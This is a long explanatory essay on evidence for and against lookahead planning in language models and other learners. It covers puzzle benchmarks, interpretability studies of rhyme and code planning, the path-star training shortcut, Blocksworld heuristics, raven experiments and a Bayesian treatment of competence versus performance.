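In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answer this objection by looking at where the first wrong move occurs. With eight disks it typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks around move 100 of 1,023. A model that had only stopped early would have written only correct moves before stopping, so their reply is convincing for these failures.

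The position of the errors also casts doubt on the simple arithmetic above. A first error around move 45 suggests a risk of roughly one in 45 per move. At that rate, a model would fail about half of the five-disk puzzles, which need 31 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. The risk per move must therefore have been higher in the larger puzzles, possibly because the model has to keep track of more disks.

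Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. The models wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that they could state the method. But the program is a standard exercise that was probably in their training data, and a computer would carry out the moves, so the result is weak evidence that they could plan a solution to an unfamiliar puzzle.

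His criticism of another puzzle, River Crossing, was decisive. Several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. If the boat holds only three people, six or more pairs can't get across. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted every answer as a failure. They removed these cases from the revised version, but noted that the models had mostly failed from three pairs on, even though three pairs need only 11 crossings.

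#### Reruns with shorter answers

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. This should have solved the problem if token limits were the main cause, but Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they had trouble with as few as four disks and often got stuck in endless loops of legal moves.

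This is further evidence that the token limit is not the full explanation. But shorter answers still require the same total number of correct moves, so an error in any request ruins the solution. Starting in the middle may even be harder, because the model has to work out the next part of the method from the position of the disks. Each result also rests on only ten attempts.

Gemini reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Its hardest cases had only four or five pairs, but a boat for three. With the larger boat, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until all 100 pairs are across after 197 crossings. Nobody is separated from their agent. With the smaller boat, the solver has to split pairs up and foresee who will end up together. A long solution can therefore require much less lookahead than a short one.

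These reruns used a 2025 model, and more recent models have written valid plans of over 200 steps in several planning domains. The dispute is now of interest mainly because it produced different explanations for wrong answers.

### Finding a plan and carrying it out

Shojaee and colleagues put a solution method in the prompt, but the models failed at about the same point as before. This surprised the researchers, because following a method should take much less work than finding one. They took the result as a sign of a deeper limitation in following logical steps.

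For the Tower of Hanoi, the result suggests that finding the method was not the main difficulty. It is much weaker evidence of this for the other test, a puzzle about swapping red and blue checkers. There, the prompt gave the model a search procedure, which was to try each possible move in turn and back up when it got stuck. A model that follows this procedure still has to find the solution.

The word-and-number task of Sinha and colleagues separates the two abilities more cleanly. In the multi-turn version, the model receives one word per turn, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total. The sequence of words is the plan, so the model has nothing to decide. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

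A model can therefore fail a long task although someone else has done all the planning. If *p* is the accuracy per step, the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run falls to *s* is about

*H*<sub>*s*</sub> = ln *s* / ln *p*.

If errors are independent, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake at 99% accuracy per step, and about 693 steps at 99.9%. A small gain on a test of single steps therefore lets the model complete about ten times as many steps with the same reliability.

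In practice, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with versions that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones when the earlier answers were many but correct, but errors in those answers still made them less accurate.

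Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every previous answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

Self-conditioning is less useful for explaining the Tower of Hanoi results, because scoring stops at the first wrong move. Until then, the list of moves contains no errors for the model to imitate, though its earlier reasoning might. Still, as with Leela's wrong moves, whether slips in carrying out a correct plan show a lack of competence depends on the ability being judged. They are an auxiliary factor in a test of lookahead, but not in a test of producing 1,023 valid moves.

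### Extra time before the first move

Researchers can show that a lack of computation masks lookahead if they find the lookahead, supply more computation and change nothing else. They have come close to this with a small network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that runs three layers three times for each move and carries its internal state over to the next. A probe could read the directions of future box movements from that state, over 90% of them 50 steps in advance. When the researchers edited the state to change a planned direction, the network changed its actions accordingly in up to 82.5% of cases, by their most generous measure, so the network was using the plan to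 choose its actions.

They then showed the network the starting position several times, letting it update its state while its moves had no effect. Six of these thinking steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. During these steps, the plan decoded by the probe became longer and more accurate. In the levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, it otherwise put the first box on a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that thinking steps also helped another agent of this type on medium and hard levels.

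The network sometimes gained time on its own by walking in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step lowered its score. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and six forced thinking steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equally long wait, the network usually made the same moves afterward.

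This is one of the clearest examples of a removable mask. The weights, the level and the rules all stayed the same, and waiting gave the network no hint about the solution. This mask accounts for only a small share of the network's failures, though, and results were slightly worse with more than 16 thinking steps than with fewer.

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains why the plan takes time to form. It found that the network stores each planned move at the square where it will happen. The network links these moves into paths, which it extends one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another path can take over.

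The 2024 study adapted the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to accept larger ones. On simple zigzag corridors, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 on, no matter how much time it had to compute. The 2025 study made the connections that extend a path 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level. The original connections seem to have been too weak to keep such a long path active.

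That second repair is harder to interpret as removing something that hid the network's competence, because it changed the mechanism that builds the plan, even though it gave the network no information about the level. The original network had the right method in a form that didn't reach far enough, somewhat like Maha's slightly faulty map.

### Commitments made too early

More computation helps only if the system uses it to reconsider what it is about to do. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning often does not. In their account, a language model working as an agent gives each available action a score for how plausible it looks now and takes the best one:

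π(*s*) = argmax<sub>*a*</sub> *û*(*s*, *a*),

where *s* is the current situation and *û* is the score. Suppose three actions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and only the last leads to the goal. The agent takes the first and spends the rest of the task reasoning carefully from a bad position. Keeping the two best options open, a method called beam search, doesn't help, because the third is already gone. Wang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of options kept open, there is a problem in which the agent discards the right one at the first step.

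They tested this on questions that require following several links through a database of facts, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. Each question came with a part of the database guaranteed to contain a path to the answer. As the paths got longer, accuracy fell quickly when the agent took the step that looked best, and almost as quickly with beam search. Accuracy fell less when the agent simulated what would follow each action before choosing.

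The first step mattered most. The three methods did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first action, but all failed when the forced action looked good and did not lead to a useful result. The researchers' system, FLARE, explores possible continuations, uses the results to rate the next action, takes only that action and then starts again. With FLARE, the 8-billion-parameter model often outperformed GPT-4o reasoning step by step.

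The proofs assume that the score ignores the future. A model with lookahead violates this assumption because later outcomes already affect the score it gives an action. The proofs therefore can't show that language models fail to plan. Experiments are needed to determine whether the assumption holds for a particular model. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model without the training in long written reasoning that newer models receive. Those newer models can consider an option in writing and drop it before they act.

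A longer chain of thought does not guarantee that a model will consider alternatives. On the hardest puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often settled on a wrong solution early in its reasoning and spent its remaining tokens on it. This is the failure that Wang and colleagues describe, and it occurred even though the model had plenty of room to explore other solutions.

FLARE's success also shows something different from the Sokoban result. The Sokoban network got only extra time, while FLARE gave the language model a search procedure that simulates the consequences of its actions. The better score was achieved by the model and the procedure together, as GPT-4's was when a program checked its plans. Researchers could test whether the model itself can look further ahead by giving it the same number of reasoning tokens either all before the first action or spread across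 the task. If its first action improved when the tokens came early, the model would have been acting before it had finished planning. If only the search procedure helped, the model's lack of lookahead would be the better explanation.

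## Good results without lookahead

A system that takes whatever step looks best at the moment can still succeed at tasks where poor early choices do little harm. Writing the couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned is one such task, because a model can write most of a line and still find a rhyme at the end.

### A rhyme chosen at the last word

The small open model Gemma-2-2B completed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." This rhymes as well as Claude's "starving rabbit". But in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues found no sign that Gemma had prepared its rhyme in advance.

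They count a feature as planning a later word only if it passes two tests:

- **Future-token encoding.** The feature must promote the later word. The researchers multiply the feature's direction by the model's output weights, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the later word has to be near the top.
- **Precursor influence.** The researchers weaken the feature at an earlier position and let the model continue from there. The next token has to change, at least one token on the way to the later word has to change, and the later word has to disappear.

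If a feature promotes the later word but has an effect only just before the model writes it, they call this improvisation.

No feature passed both tests at any point before "habit". Among the features that produced the word, the researchers found one group for sounds like those in "grab it" and another for compulsion, as in "had to" and "must". The features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the last word. Gemma seems to have settled on "habit" only at the end of the line, where it fit both the rhyme and the theme.

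This is a negative result for one couplet, and the method could have missed a plan. The features covered only certain parts of the network, and they came from the base model, the version before training to follow instructions. But Jacopin's patching test on the same model did not find a plan either, so improvisation is the more likely explanation.

### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani and colleagues also ran their tests on 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma had solved. They found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and could not assign either label to the other 36.

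In one task, Gemma had to write a Python program that sorts a list of pairs by the second element. Python counts positions from 0, so the sort command needs an extra instruction containing the number 1. A feature promoting "1" was already active when Gemma wrote the comma before this instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, Gemma closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the 1, and produced a program that failed.

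The researchers use the label "can't say" when an intervention has an effect but the cause is ambiguous. In one case, the later token was "for", which also appeared in the prompt, so the feature might have represented the word in the prompt rather than the one Gemma was going to write. In another, suppressing the feature for a minus sign turned the program into nonsense. The intervention may have removed a plan, but it was strong enough that it might have damaged almost any output.

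Some of the cases labeled as planning are doubtful too. One task involved the tetrahedral numbers, a sequence whose correct formula contains *n* + 2. Suppressing a "2" feature made Gemma write a different, incorrect program. The earliest such feature was at the word "find" in the task description, in the network's first layer, and the model probably could not have chosen a formula after so little processing. The researchers acknowledge that some features pass both tests although most of the tokens they promote are unrelated to the task.

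The base model solved all 11 tasks on which it improvised but only 7 of the 13 on which it planned. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and suppressing the minus-sign feature produced the correct formula. So planning did not guarantee a correct program, and the model often wrote one without planning.

These results don't show that small models never plan. Maar and colleagues also tested their 23 models on questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart", steering the models at the question mark. Steering toward the other noun changed the article too, even in the smallest models. The researchers interpret this as backward planning, but a vector computed from questions about eyes might promote "an" directly as well as "eye".

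### Qwen-3 couplets

Gemma's couplet is a single example. Hanna and Ameisen tested rhyming on 985 first lines in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The 14B Qwen-3 model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80% of the time.

One of its couplets reads "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model began the second line with little sign of a plan. Partway through, features for the approaching end of a line became active and caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line. This brought forward the "-ayed" sound, which influenced the choice of "laid". The model had already stored the sound, but apparently retrieved it only when the line was nearly finished.

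To test whether the rhyme sound also affects words earlier in the second line, the researchers weakened the old rhyme's features at the end of the first line and strengthened those of a new rhyme. The 14B model then ended about 40% of its second lines with the new rhyme. Words in the middle of the line also changed, which at first looks like backward planning.

The researchers also tested whether the new words made the new rhyme easier to reach. They removed the last word from second lines written with and without steering, then had the steered models supply it. If the steered lines had prepared for the new rhyme, the models should have produced it more often after those lines, but it was about equally likely after either kind. Without steering, the models completed the steered lines with the old rhyme almost 60% of the time.

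The new rhyme features might have been strong enough to override any help from the surrounding words, but success was far from certain in both cases, so a large benefit should have been visible. The larger models showed a slight trend toward backward planning. But for most of these couplets, remembering a sound and choosing a word late is enough to explain the rhymes.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If a model fails to choose "an" for an upcoming "accountant", the training text supplies the "an" anyway, and the model can predict the noun from there.

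### A first step that training fails to teach

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a small puzzle called the path-star task, in which this kind of help prevents a model from learning to plan. Several paths lead out from one starting point, and the model has to write the path that ends at a given goal.

```
        2 → 8 → 1
      ↗
    5
      ↘
        7 → 3 → 6  (goal)
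```

The model receives the connections instead of the drawing. They come in random order, such as 3→6, 5→2, 8→1, 7→3, 2→8, 5→7, followed by the start, 5, and the goal, 6. Only the first step requires a choice. The model can find the correct first step by working backward from 6 to 3 and from 3 to 7.

In standard training, the model predicts each step with the correct earlier steps in front of it:

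| Steps already given | Step to predict | Simple rule that works |
|---|---:|---|
| 5 | 7 | None |
| 5, 7 | 3 | Find the connection that starts at 7 |
| 5, 7, 3 | 6 | Find the connection that starts at 3 |

The model quickly learns the simple rule, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the "Clever Hans cheat" after the horse that responded to its questioners' cues. After that, the first step is the only one from which it can learn to work backward.

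That is difficult because the model gets no credit for a partly correct method. It has to link several lookups, and if any of them is wrong, the model picks the right first step only by chance. With ten candidate operations for each lookup, there are 1,000 possible chains of three lookups and 10 billion chains of ten.

Transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, both failed in this way. With two paths, they wrote the correct one about half the time, and with five, about a fifth of the time. To confirm the cause, the researchers gave the models a randomly chosen first step. In most cases, the models then followed that path to its end almost perfectly, whether or not it led to the goal.

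Scoring each step separately, with the correct earlier steps shown to the model, could hide this failure. In the drawn example, a model that guesses the first step and copies the rest gets the first step right half the time and every later step right. Its average accuracy per step is 83%, and would be 97.5% on a path of 20 steps, but it reaches the goal only half the time.

The puzzle contains a new graph each time. When a model learns one fixed graph from many example paths, it can write whole routes correctly without lookahead. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, analyze a simplified transformer that scores each possible next point *k* as

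score(*k*) = *M*(current, *k*) + *V*(goal, *k*).

*M* is high if the training paths went directly from the current point to *k*, and *V* is high if *k* appeared on paths to this goal. The model then works like a driver who follows the signs to a town at every intersection without knowing the road after the next turn. In earlier work, such training gave over 90% accuracy when the start or one of its neighbors had appeared on a path to the goal, but only about 60% when the model had to combine paths over a longer gap.

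### Changing the training

Bachmann and Nagarajan found that even models trained from scratch could learn the path-star task if they wrote the path backward. Each step then requires one lookup, so a high score on this version doesn't require lookahead either. They also tried replacing the correct earlier steps with a meaningless token during training. This was usually too hard for the models, but on some easier graphs the models learned the whole path, learning the steps nearest the goal first.

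Multi-token prediction is a less drastic change. It adds outputs to the network so that it predicts *k* tokens at once in training, with the loss

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (1/*k*) Σ<sub>*m*</sub> log *p*<sub>*m*</sub>(*x*<sub>*t*+*m*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *T* is the length of the text, *m* runs from 1 to *k*, and *p*<sub>*m*</sub> is the output for the token *m* places ahead. With *k* = 2, the model in the example has to predict both 7 and 3 when it has seen only 5, so it can't find the 3 by copying from the 7.

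Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that training a model to predict one extra token raised its accuracy from 50% to 100% on graphs with two paths of five points each. The model still wrote one token at a time when tested. In a small network, the first layer attended to the goal and the second found the point before it. This pattern would be expected from lookahead for the first step, but the graph they analyzed in detail had only one point between start and goal, so a single lookup was enough. They saw similar attention patterns in a larger network on paths of five points.

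Another test used a graph that branches at every point before the last, which makes the copying rule useless. Standard training began to work on this graph with enough data, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so it helps with more than preventing the cheat.

Standard training can also succeed if the task changes slightly. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) randomly hid or replaced some of the earlier steps, and models learned to solve the puzzle on small graphs but struggled as the graphs grew. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary models to predict the list of connections as well as the path. The models solved the puzzle, but the data they needed grew rapidly with the size of the graph.

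Diffusion models needed much less data than ordinary models. They start with a blank path and can fill in the positions in any order, and they learned to work from the goal back to the start, so each step was an easy lookup from a point already written. When they were asked for only the first step and couldn't write the later ones beforehand, they needed about as much data as ordinary models. Their advantage came from the order of writing, and a test of finished paths would not have distinguished this from better lookahead.

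Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, also trained models on the first step alone, which leaves nothing to copy. A small transformer learned the task when the goal was three steps away, as in the drawing, but failed at four, so copying can't be the whole problem. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with only examples in its prompt and its written reasoning turned off. To count as reaching a distance, a model only had to do detectably better than chance. Models trained to work backward in writing solved 20-step puzzles.

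### Moving every block to the table

Bohnet maps Blocksworld onto the path-star task. The table is the starting point and each tower is a path leading out from it. The prompt lists facts such as "b7 is on b4" in random order, so to uncover a block, a solver has to work out which tower the block is in and trace the blocks above it.

A solver can avoid lookahead by following a fixed rule: move every block to the table, then build the goal. The plan is always valid because every tower has a top block to remove, the table has unlimited space, and no move makes the goal unreachable. The solver has to read the arrangement and keep track of its moves, but it never has to compare the consequences of two moves. Retrieving a familiar plan also avoids planning, but this rule works even on arrangements that nobody has seen before.

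When the goal specifies every block's position, the rule makes at most twice as many moves as the shortest plan, provided it leaves alone the blocks that are already in their final position. It moves each of the others at most twice, and any plan has to move each of them at least once.

Even requiring the shortest plan doesn't always reveal lookahead, because the fixed rule sometimes produces that plan. It does so in the six-step example that appeared under both ordinary and Mystery Blocksworld names. The rule puts the red block on the table, which leaves no block on top of another, and then builds the tower in the remaining four steps.

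Suppose instead that a red block is on a blue one and a yellow block is on a green one. The goal is a tower with blue at the bottom, yellow in the middle and red on top.

| Method | Moves |
|---|---|
| Shortest plan | Red to table, yellow onto blue, red onto yellow |
| Everything to the table first | Red to table, yellow to table, yellow onto blue, red onto yellow |

Here, moving the yellow block first wastes a move, which a solver can tell only from the goal. A better test would add a second problem with the same starting arrangement but with the goal of green at the bottom, red in the middle and yellow on top. In that problem, yellow has to go to the table first, so a solver that always starts with the same block would fail one of the two. A solver could still pass both by always uncovering the block that belongs at the bottom, so the test would also need problems in which this rule gives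 a longer plan than necessary.

Bohnet tested Gemini 3 Pro on shortest plans for much larger problems. In the standard sets, each tower contained at most one block that the goal mentions. The shortest plan is then to put the blocks above each goal block on the table and stack the goal blocks in order. Its length is

*C* = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> 2 · depth(*b*) + 2(*g* − 1),

where *g* is the number of goal blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of goal block *b*. A plan of this length can't come from moving every block to the table, but it doesn't require weighing alternatives either, because every block in the way goes there.

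A harder set of problems put two goal blocks in each tower, so simply clearing and stacking was no longer the shortest method. Gemini solved about 58% of the problems in both sets, so a score for valid plans alone would have shown no difference. But the share it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet suggests that Gemini fell back on a less efficient clearing method.

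These figures are hard to reconcile with Bohnet's statement that Gemini's successful plans in the standard set stay at the shortest length. If Gemini solved 58% of the problems and only 21% optimally, nearly two thirds of its valid plans were longer than necessary. Its written reasoning doesn't show how it planned either. Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, which Bohnet takes as evidence of step-by-step simulation. But a fixed clearing procedure would also make the token count grow steadily with plan length, and Bohnet concedes that Gemini may have been repeating a pattern.

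Requiring the shortest plan makes a better test only when simple rules produce longer plans. Even then, a system may look ahead well enough to find a valid plan and still miss the shortest one. Success on carefully chosen problems is therefore fairly good evidence of planning, but failure is only weak evidence that the system did not look ahead at all.

### Ravens and stored values

Animal researchers have had a similar dispute. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, taught ravens to open a box with a stone and to trade a bottle cap for food. The researchers later offered the birds a choice of objects when neither the box nor the trading partner was there. The ravens usually took the useful object and used it when they got the chance, even 17 hours later. They also often chose it over a small treat.

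This looks like planning for a future event. But Johan Lind reproduced the main pattern with a simulation that has no representation of the future event, in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018). The simulated animal learns two kinds of value. One, *v*, is the value of responding to a stimulus *S* with a behavior *B*, and the other, *w*, is the value that *S* itself has acquired:

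Δ*v*(*S*, *B*) = α [*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *v*(*S*, *B*)]

Δ*w*(*S*) = α [*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *w*(*S*)]

*S*′ is the stimulus that follows, *u* is its built-in value, which is high for food, and α sets the speed of learning. During training, the stone comes before food, so the stone acquires a high *w* and picking it up becomes rewarding in itself. When the animal later sees the stone among unfamiliar objects, it takes it because of this stored value, much as the simplified transformer picks points that have led to the goal before. If the value is high enough, the animal also chooses the stone over a small treat.

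Lind concluded that associative learning could not be ruled out as a complete explanation, which is weaker than showing that ravens don't plan. Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf had raised a similar objection in 2017, and Osvath and Kabadayi rejected it in a reply titled *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*. The original study also reports that the ravens took into account how soon they could use the object, which a single stored value for the stone doesn't easily explain.

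A stronger test offers two tools that were equally useful in the past, only one of which will be useful next time. Boeckle and colleagues ran such a test in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020). They showed crows one of two devices, offered them a choice of objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the device ten minutes after that. The crows chose the right tool for the device and ignored tools that had been useful before. A general liking for useful tools can't explain this. But a crow might still have learned to pick a particular tool after seeing a particular device, without representing that the device would return.

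### Competence by another method

A method without lookahead can still reflect real competence. Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. In their example, a model that has memorized a huge table of sums isn't competent at addition, because it fails on sums outside the table, but a model with a general procedure is competent even if no person adds that way.

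They anticipate the objection that human thinking should be the standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from text people wrote. They reply that human abilities are a reasonable place to start looking, but that a system shouldn't have to carry out an ability the way a person does to count as having it. Whether a model has the ability is then an empirical question.

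By this standard, a system that follows the copying rule in the path-star task is not competent at finding paths, because the rule fails whenever the first guess is wrong. The rule of moving every block to the table is much more general. A system that follows this rule reliably, for any number of blocks and whatever names are used, is competent at producing valid Blocksworld plans. Calling such a system a mimic makes sense only if the test was meant to detect lookahead.

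But this argument doesn't make the rule a form of lookahead. Leela's chess network has lookahead without resembling a person, so the method isn't unique to humans. The difference also affects performance when the task changes. If the table had room for only three blocks, a solver using the fixed rule would get stuck on many larger problems that still have a solution. A solver that represents where its moves lead could detect that it will run out of space and put a block on another tower instead.

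## How planning failures and lookahead findings can both be true

GPT-4's failures at stacking blocks and Claude 3.5 Haiku's "rabbit" couplet contradict each other only if we summarize them as "language models can't plan" and "language models plan ahead". Neither experiment tested such a general claim.

### What each claim says

A behavioral failure means that a given model does not reliably produce valid plans of a given length under given conditions. This is a claim about a rate, so a few successes don't refute it. A lookahead finding means that a model sometimes represents a later item and uses it to choose an earlier one. One well-tested case is enough to establish this, even if the model fails on many other tasks.

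The two results differ in other ways too:

| | GPT-4 and the blocks | Claude and the couplet |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| **Task** | Stack three to five blocks in a required order | Finish a rhyming couplet |
| **Horizon** | A whole plan, in which each action changes what is legal next | One word at the end of the next line |
| **Frequency** | Valid plans for about 34% of problems | Features for the planned word in about half of the poems investigated |
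| **Process** | Everything from reading the problem to writing the last action | A representation inside the network |

Both kinds of claim could be true even of one model on one task, because lookahead is only part of writing a valid plan. Suppose a model reads 90% of problems correctly, finds a valid plan for 80% of those, and writes down 70% of these plans without error. It then solves 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of the problems. It would fail about half the time on a benchmark, and a study of its activations could correctly find that it usually looks ahead.

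Lookahead can even be the reason a system fails regularly. Yetman imagines someone who navigates Toronto with an accurate map but misaligns its compass rose. This person gets lost every time, and the map is part of the explanation. For Yetman, an internal state counts as a representation if it carries information about something, the system can use this information, doing so supports behavior that is stable under small changes, and the state plays a causal role in that behavior. The behavior doesn't have to succeed. Leela's lookahead was also correct in the overridden chess solutions, but other parts of the network outweighed it.

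Two models with the same success rate can also be unreliable in different ways. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates the share of problems a model solves on every attempt (its floor) from the share it solves at least once (its ceiling). In one of the paper's made-up examples, a model solves six problems out of ten on all four attempts and never solves the other four, so its floor and ceiling are both 60%. In another, a model solves nine of the ten problems on some attempts but none on all four, so its floor is 0% and its ceiling is 90%. The first model succeeds on 24 of its 40 attempts, and the second could too. The second is the better candidate for having a working mechanism that something disrupts, though lucky guesses would also raise its ceiling.

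### A pair of results that would conflict

A benchmark result conflicts with a lookahead finding only if both concern the same model, prompt and problems, and the lookahead claim extends to the written answer. Suppose an interpretability team gives a model 100 block problems that take at least eight steps. The team reports that in at least 90 of them, the model represents every step of a valid plan and these representations determine the actions it writes. That report would conflict with a benchmark team's finding that at most 20 of the same written answers are valid plans.

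If both teams were right, then in at least 70 problems a valid plan determined the written actions, yet those actions were invalid. That is impossible, so one team must have made a mistake. The interpretability team may have overestimated how much the representations control, or the benchmark team's program may have rejected valid plans because of their formatting. If the interpretability team had claimed only that the representations influence the first action, the findings would not conflict, since something else could influence that action more.

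No published pair of results comes close to this. The nearest to a direct conflict is between Maar and colleagues and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which disagree over whether open models prepare a line for its rhyme. They use the same task and similar interventions, so their disagreement needs an explanation in a way that the difference between the blocks and couplet results does not. Applying both teams' measures to the same steered lines would show how much of the disagreement comes from how they score backward planning.

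One good example of lookahead in verse refutes the general claim that language models only ever retrieve familiar continuations. But it gives very little support to the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku could work out a long plan for stacking blocks.

### How much one result should change the odds

Van Duijn and colleagues state the usual caution: success on a single test does not establish a capacity, and failure does not prove its absence. How far either should change someone's mind depends on two probabilities. Let *m* be the chance that a system with the mechanism fails the test, and *s* the chance that a system without it succeeds. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the system has the mechanism change as follows:

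odds after a failure = odds before × *m* / (1 − *s*)

odds after a success = odds before × (1 − *m*) / *s*

The table starts from even odds, a 50% chance that the system has the mechanism.

| Chance of a masked failure, *m* | Chance of a mimicked success, *s* | Chance of the mechanism after a failure | After a success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 39% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% | 64% |

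In the top row, the test has so many obstacles that a system with the mechanism fails it more often than not, so a failure lowers the probability that the system has the mechanism only from 50% to 39%. On a test with fewer obstacles, where *m* is 0.1, the same failure lowers it to about 10%.

The bottom row resembles the path-star puzzle with two paths. A model that guesses the first step and copies the rest succeeds half the time, so *s* is 0.5 and a correct answer is fairly weak evidence of lookahead. With five paths, *s* falls to 0.2, and a correct answer gives an 82% probability that the model has lookahead. Success can be much weaker evidence on block problems that accept any valid plan. If a system without lookahead has a 90% chance of succeeding by moving every block to the table first, and *m* is 0.1, success does not change the odds that a system has lookahead.

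*Deflating Deflationism* describes the same reasoning in words, as a strategy for arguing that a model lacks some capacity. A model with the capacity should succeed at every task for which the capacity is sufficient, so if it fails at one, we should be less confident that it has the capacity. Expecting success at every such task amounts to assuming that *m* is close to zero. The paper's example is a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but performs at chance on everyone else's. The paper accepts this kind of inference but argues that an isolated failure is rarely enough, because an equally good explanation may be consistent with the model having the capacity.

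The starting odds matter as much as the test. Of the 50 people who tried a block problem, 11 failed. If all of them could plan, the chance that a person who can plan fails (*m*) was 0.22. If the chance that someone who can't plan passes (*s*) is 0.05, one failure would lower the probability that a person can plan from 50% to 19%. But nobody starts at 50% when judging whether an adult can plan. If the initial probability is 99%, it is still 96% after the failure. This explains part of why people excuse a human's failure but treat a model's failure as evidence that it can't plan. Millière and Rathkopf call that asymmetry a sign of bias when nobody justifies it. Different starting odds can justify some of it, but those odds need their own evidence.

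A lookahead finding can supply such evidence. Suppose interventions have made it 95% probable that a model looks ahead in one kind of problem. If the model then fails a test where *m* is 0.6, that probability falls only to 92%. If *m* is 0.1, it falls to 67%, which would be a good reason to recheck the interventions. But a rhyme experiment raises the starting odds for block stacking only to the extent that both tasks use the same mechanism, and there is little evidence that they do.

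Repeated failures are also easy to overcount. With *m* at 0.6 and *s* at 0.05, three independent failures lower the probability that the model has the mechanism from 50% to 20%. If a single obstacle, such as a confusing format, would make a model with the mechanism fail all three problems or none, the probability falls only to 41%. That is slightly higher than after one failure, because a model without the mechanism would have had three chances to succeed by luck. A benchmark with 600 problems in the same format may contain far fewer than 600 independent pieces of evidence about the mechanism, though it measures the success rate in that format very well.

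In the calculation, the mechanism is either present or absent. That assumption fits Leela's chess puzzles better than the mid-sized Qwen-3 models, whose planning features were often too few or too weak to produce "an". For those models, it would be better to ask how long a plan the mechanism can support and how often it does so.

### The charge that competence is untestable

A defender of a model can always blame a failure on some obstacle, such as a confusing prompt, the length of the answer, or interference inside the network, so that no failure counts against the claim that the model is competent. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the same worry about human psychology. Without independent support for a theory of performance limits, researchers may be inventing the limits to protect a theory of competence from contrary evidence.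 They add that researchers rarely provide this support even for people, and that many cognitive scientists doubt that the distinction between competence and performance is as absolute as some linguists have claimed.

A defender who excuses every failure also loses successes as evidence. If *s* is 0.05 and the defender sets *m* to 0.95, then *m* / (1 − *s*) and (1 − *m*) / *s* both equal 1, so neither failures nor successes count as evidence. The defender must use the same *m* for failures and successes on the same test. Skeptics face the same restriction with *s*. If they explain every success as memorization, they make *s* so high that the test can no longer count for or against the mechanism.

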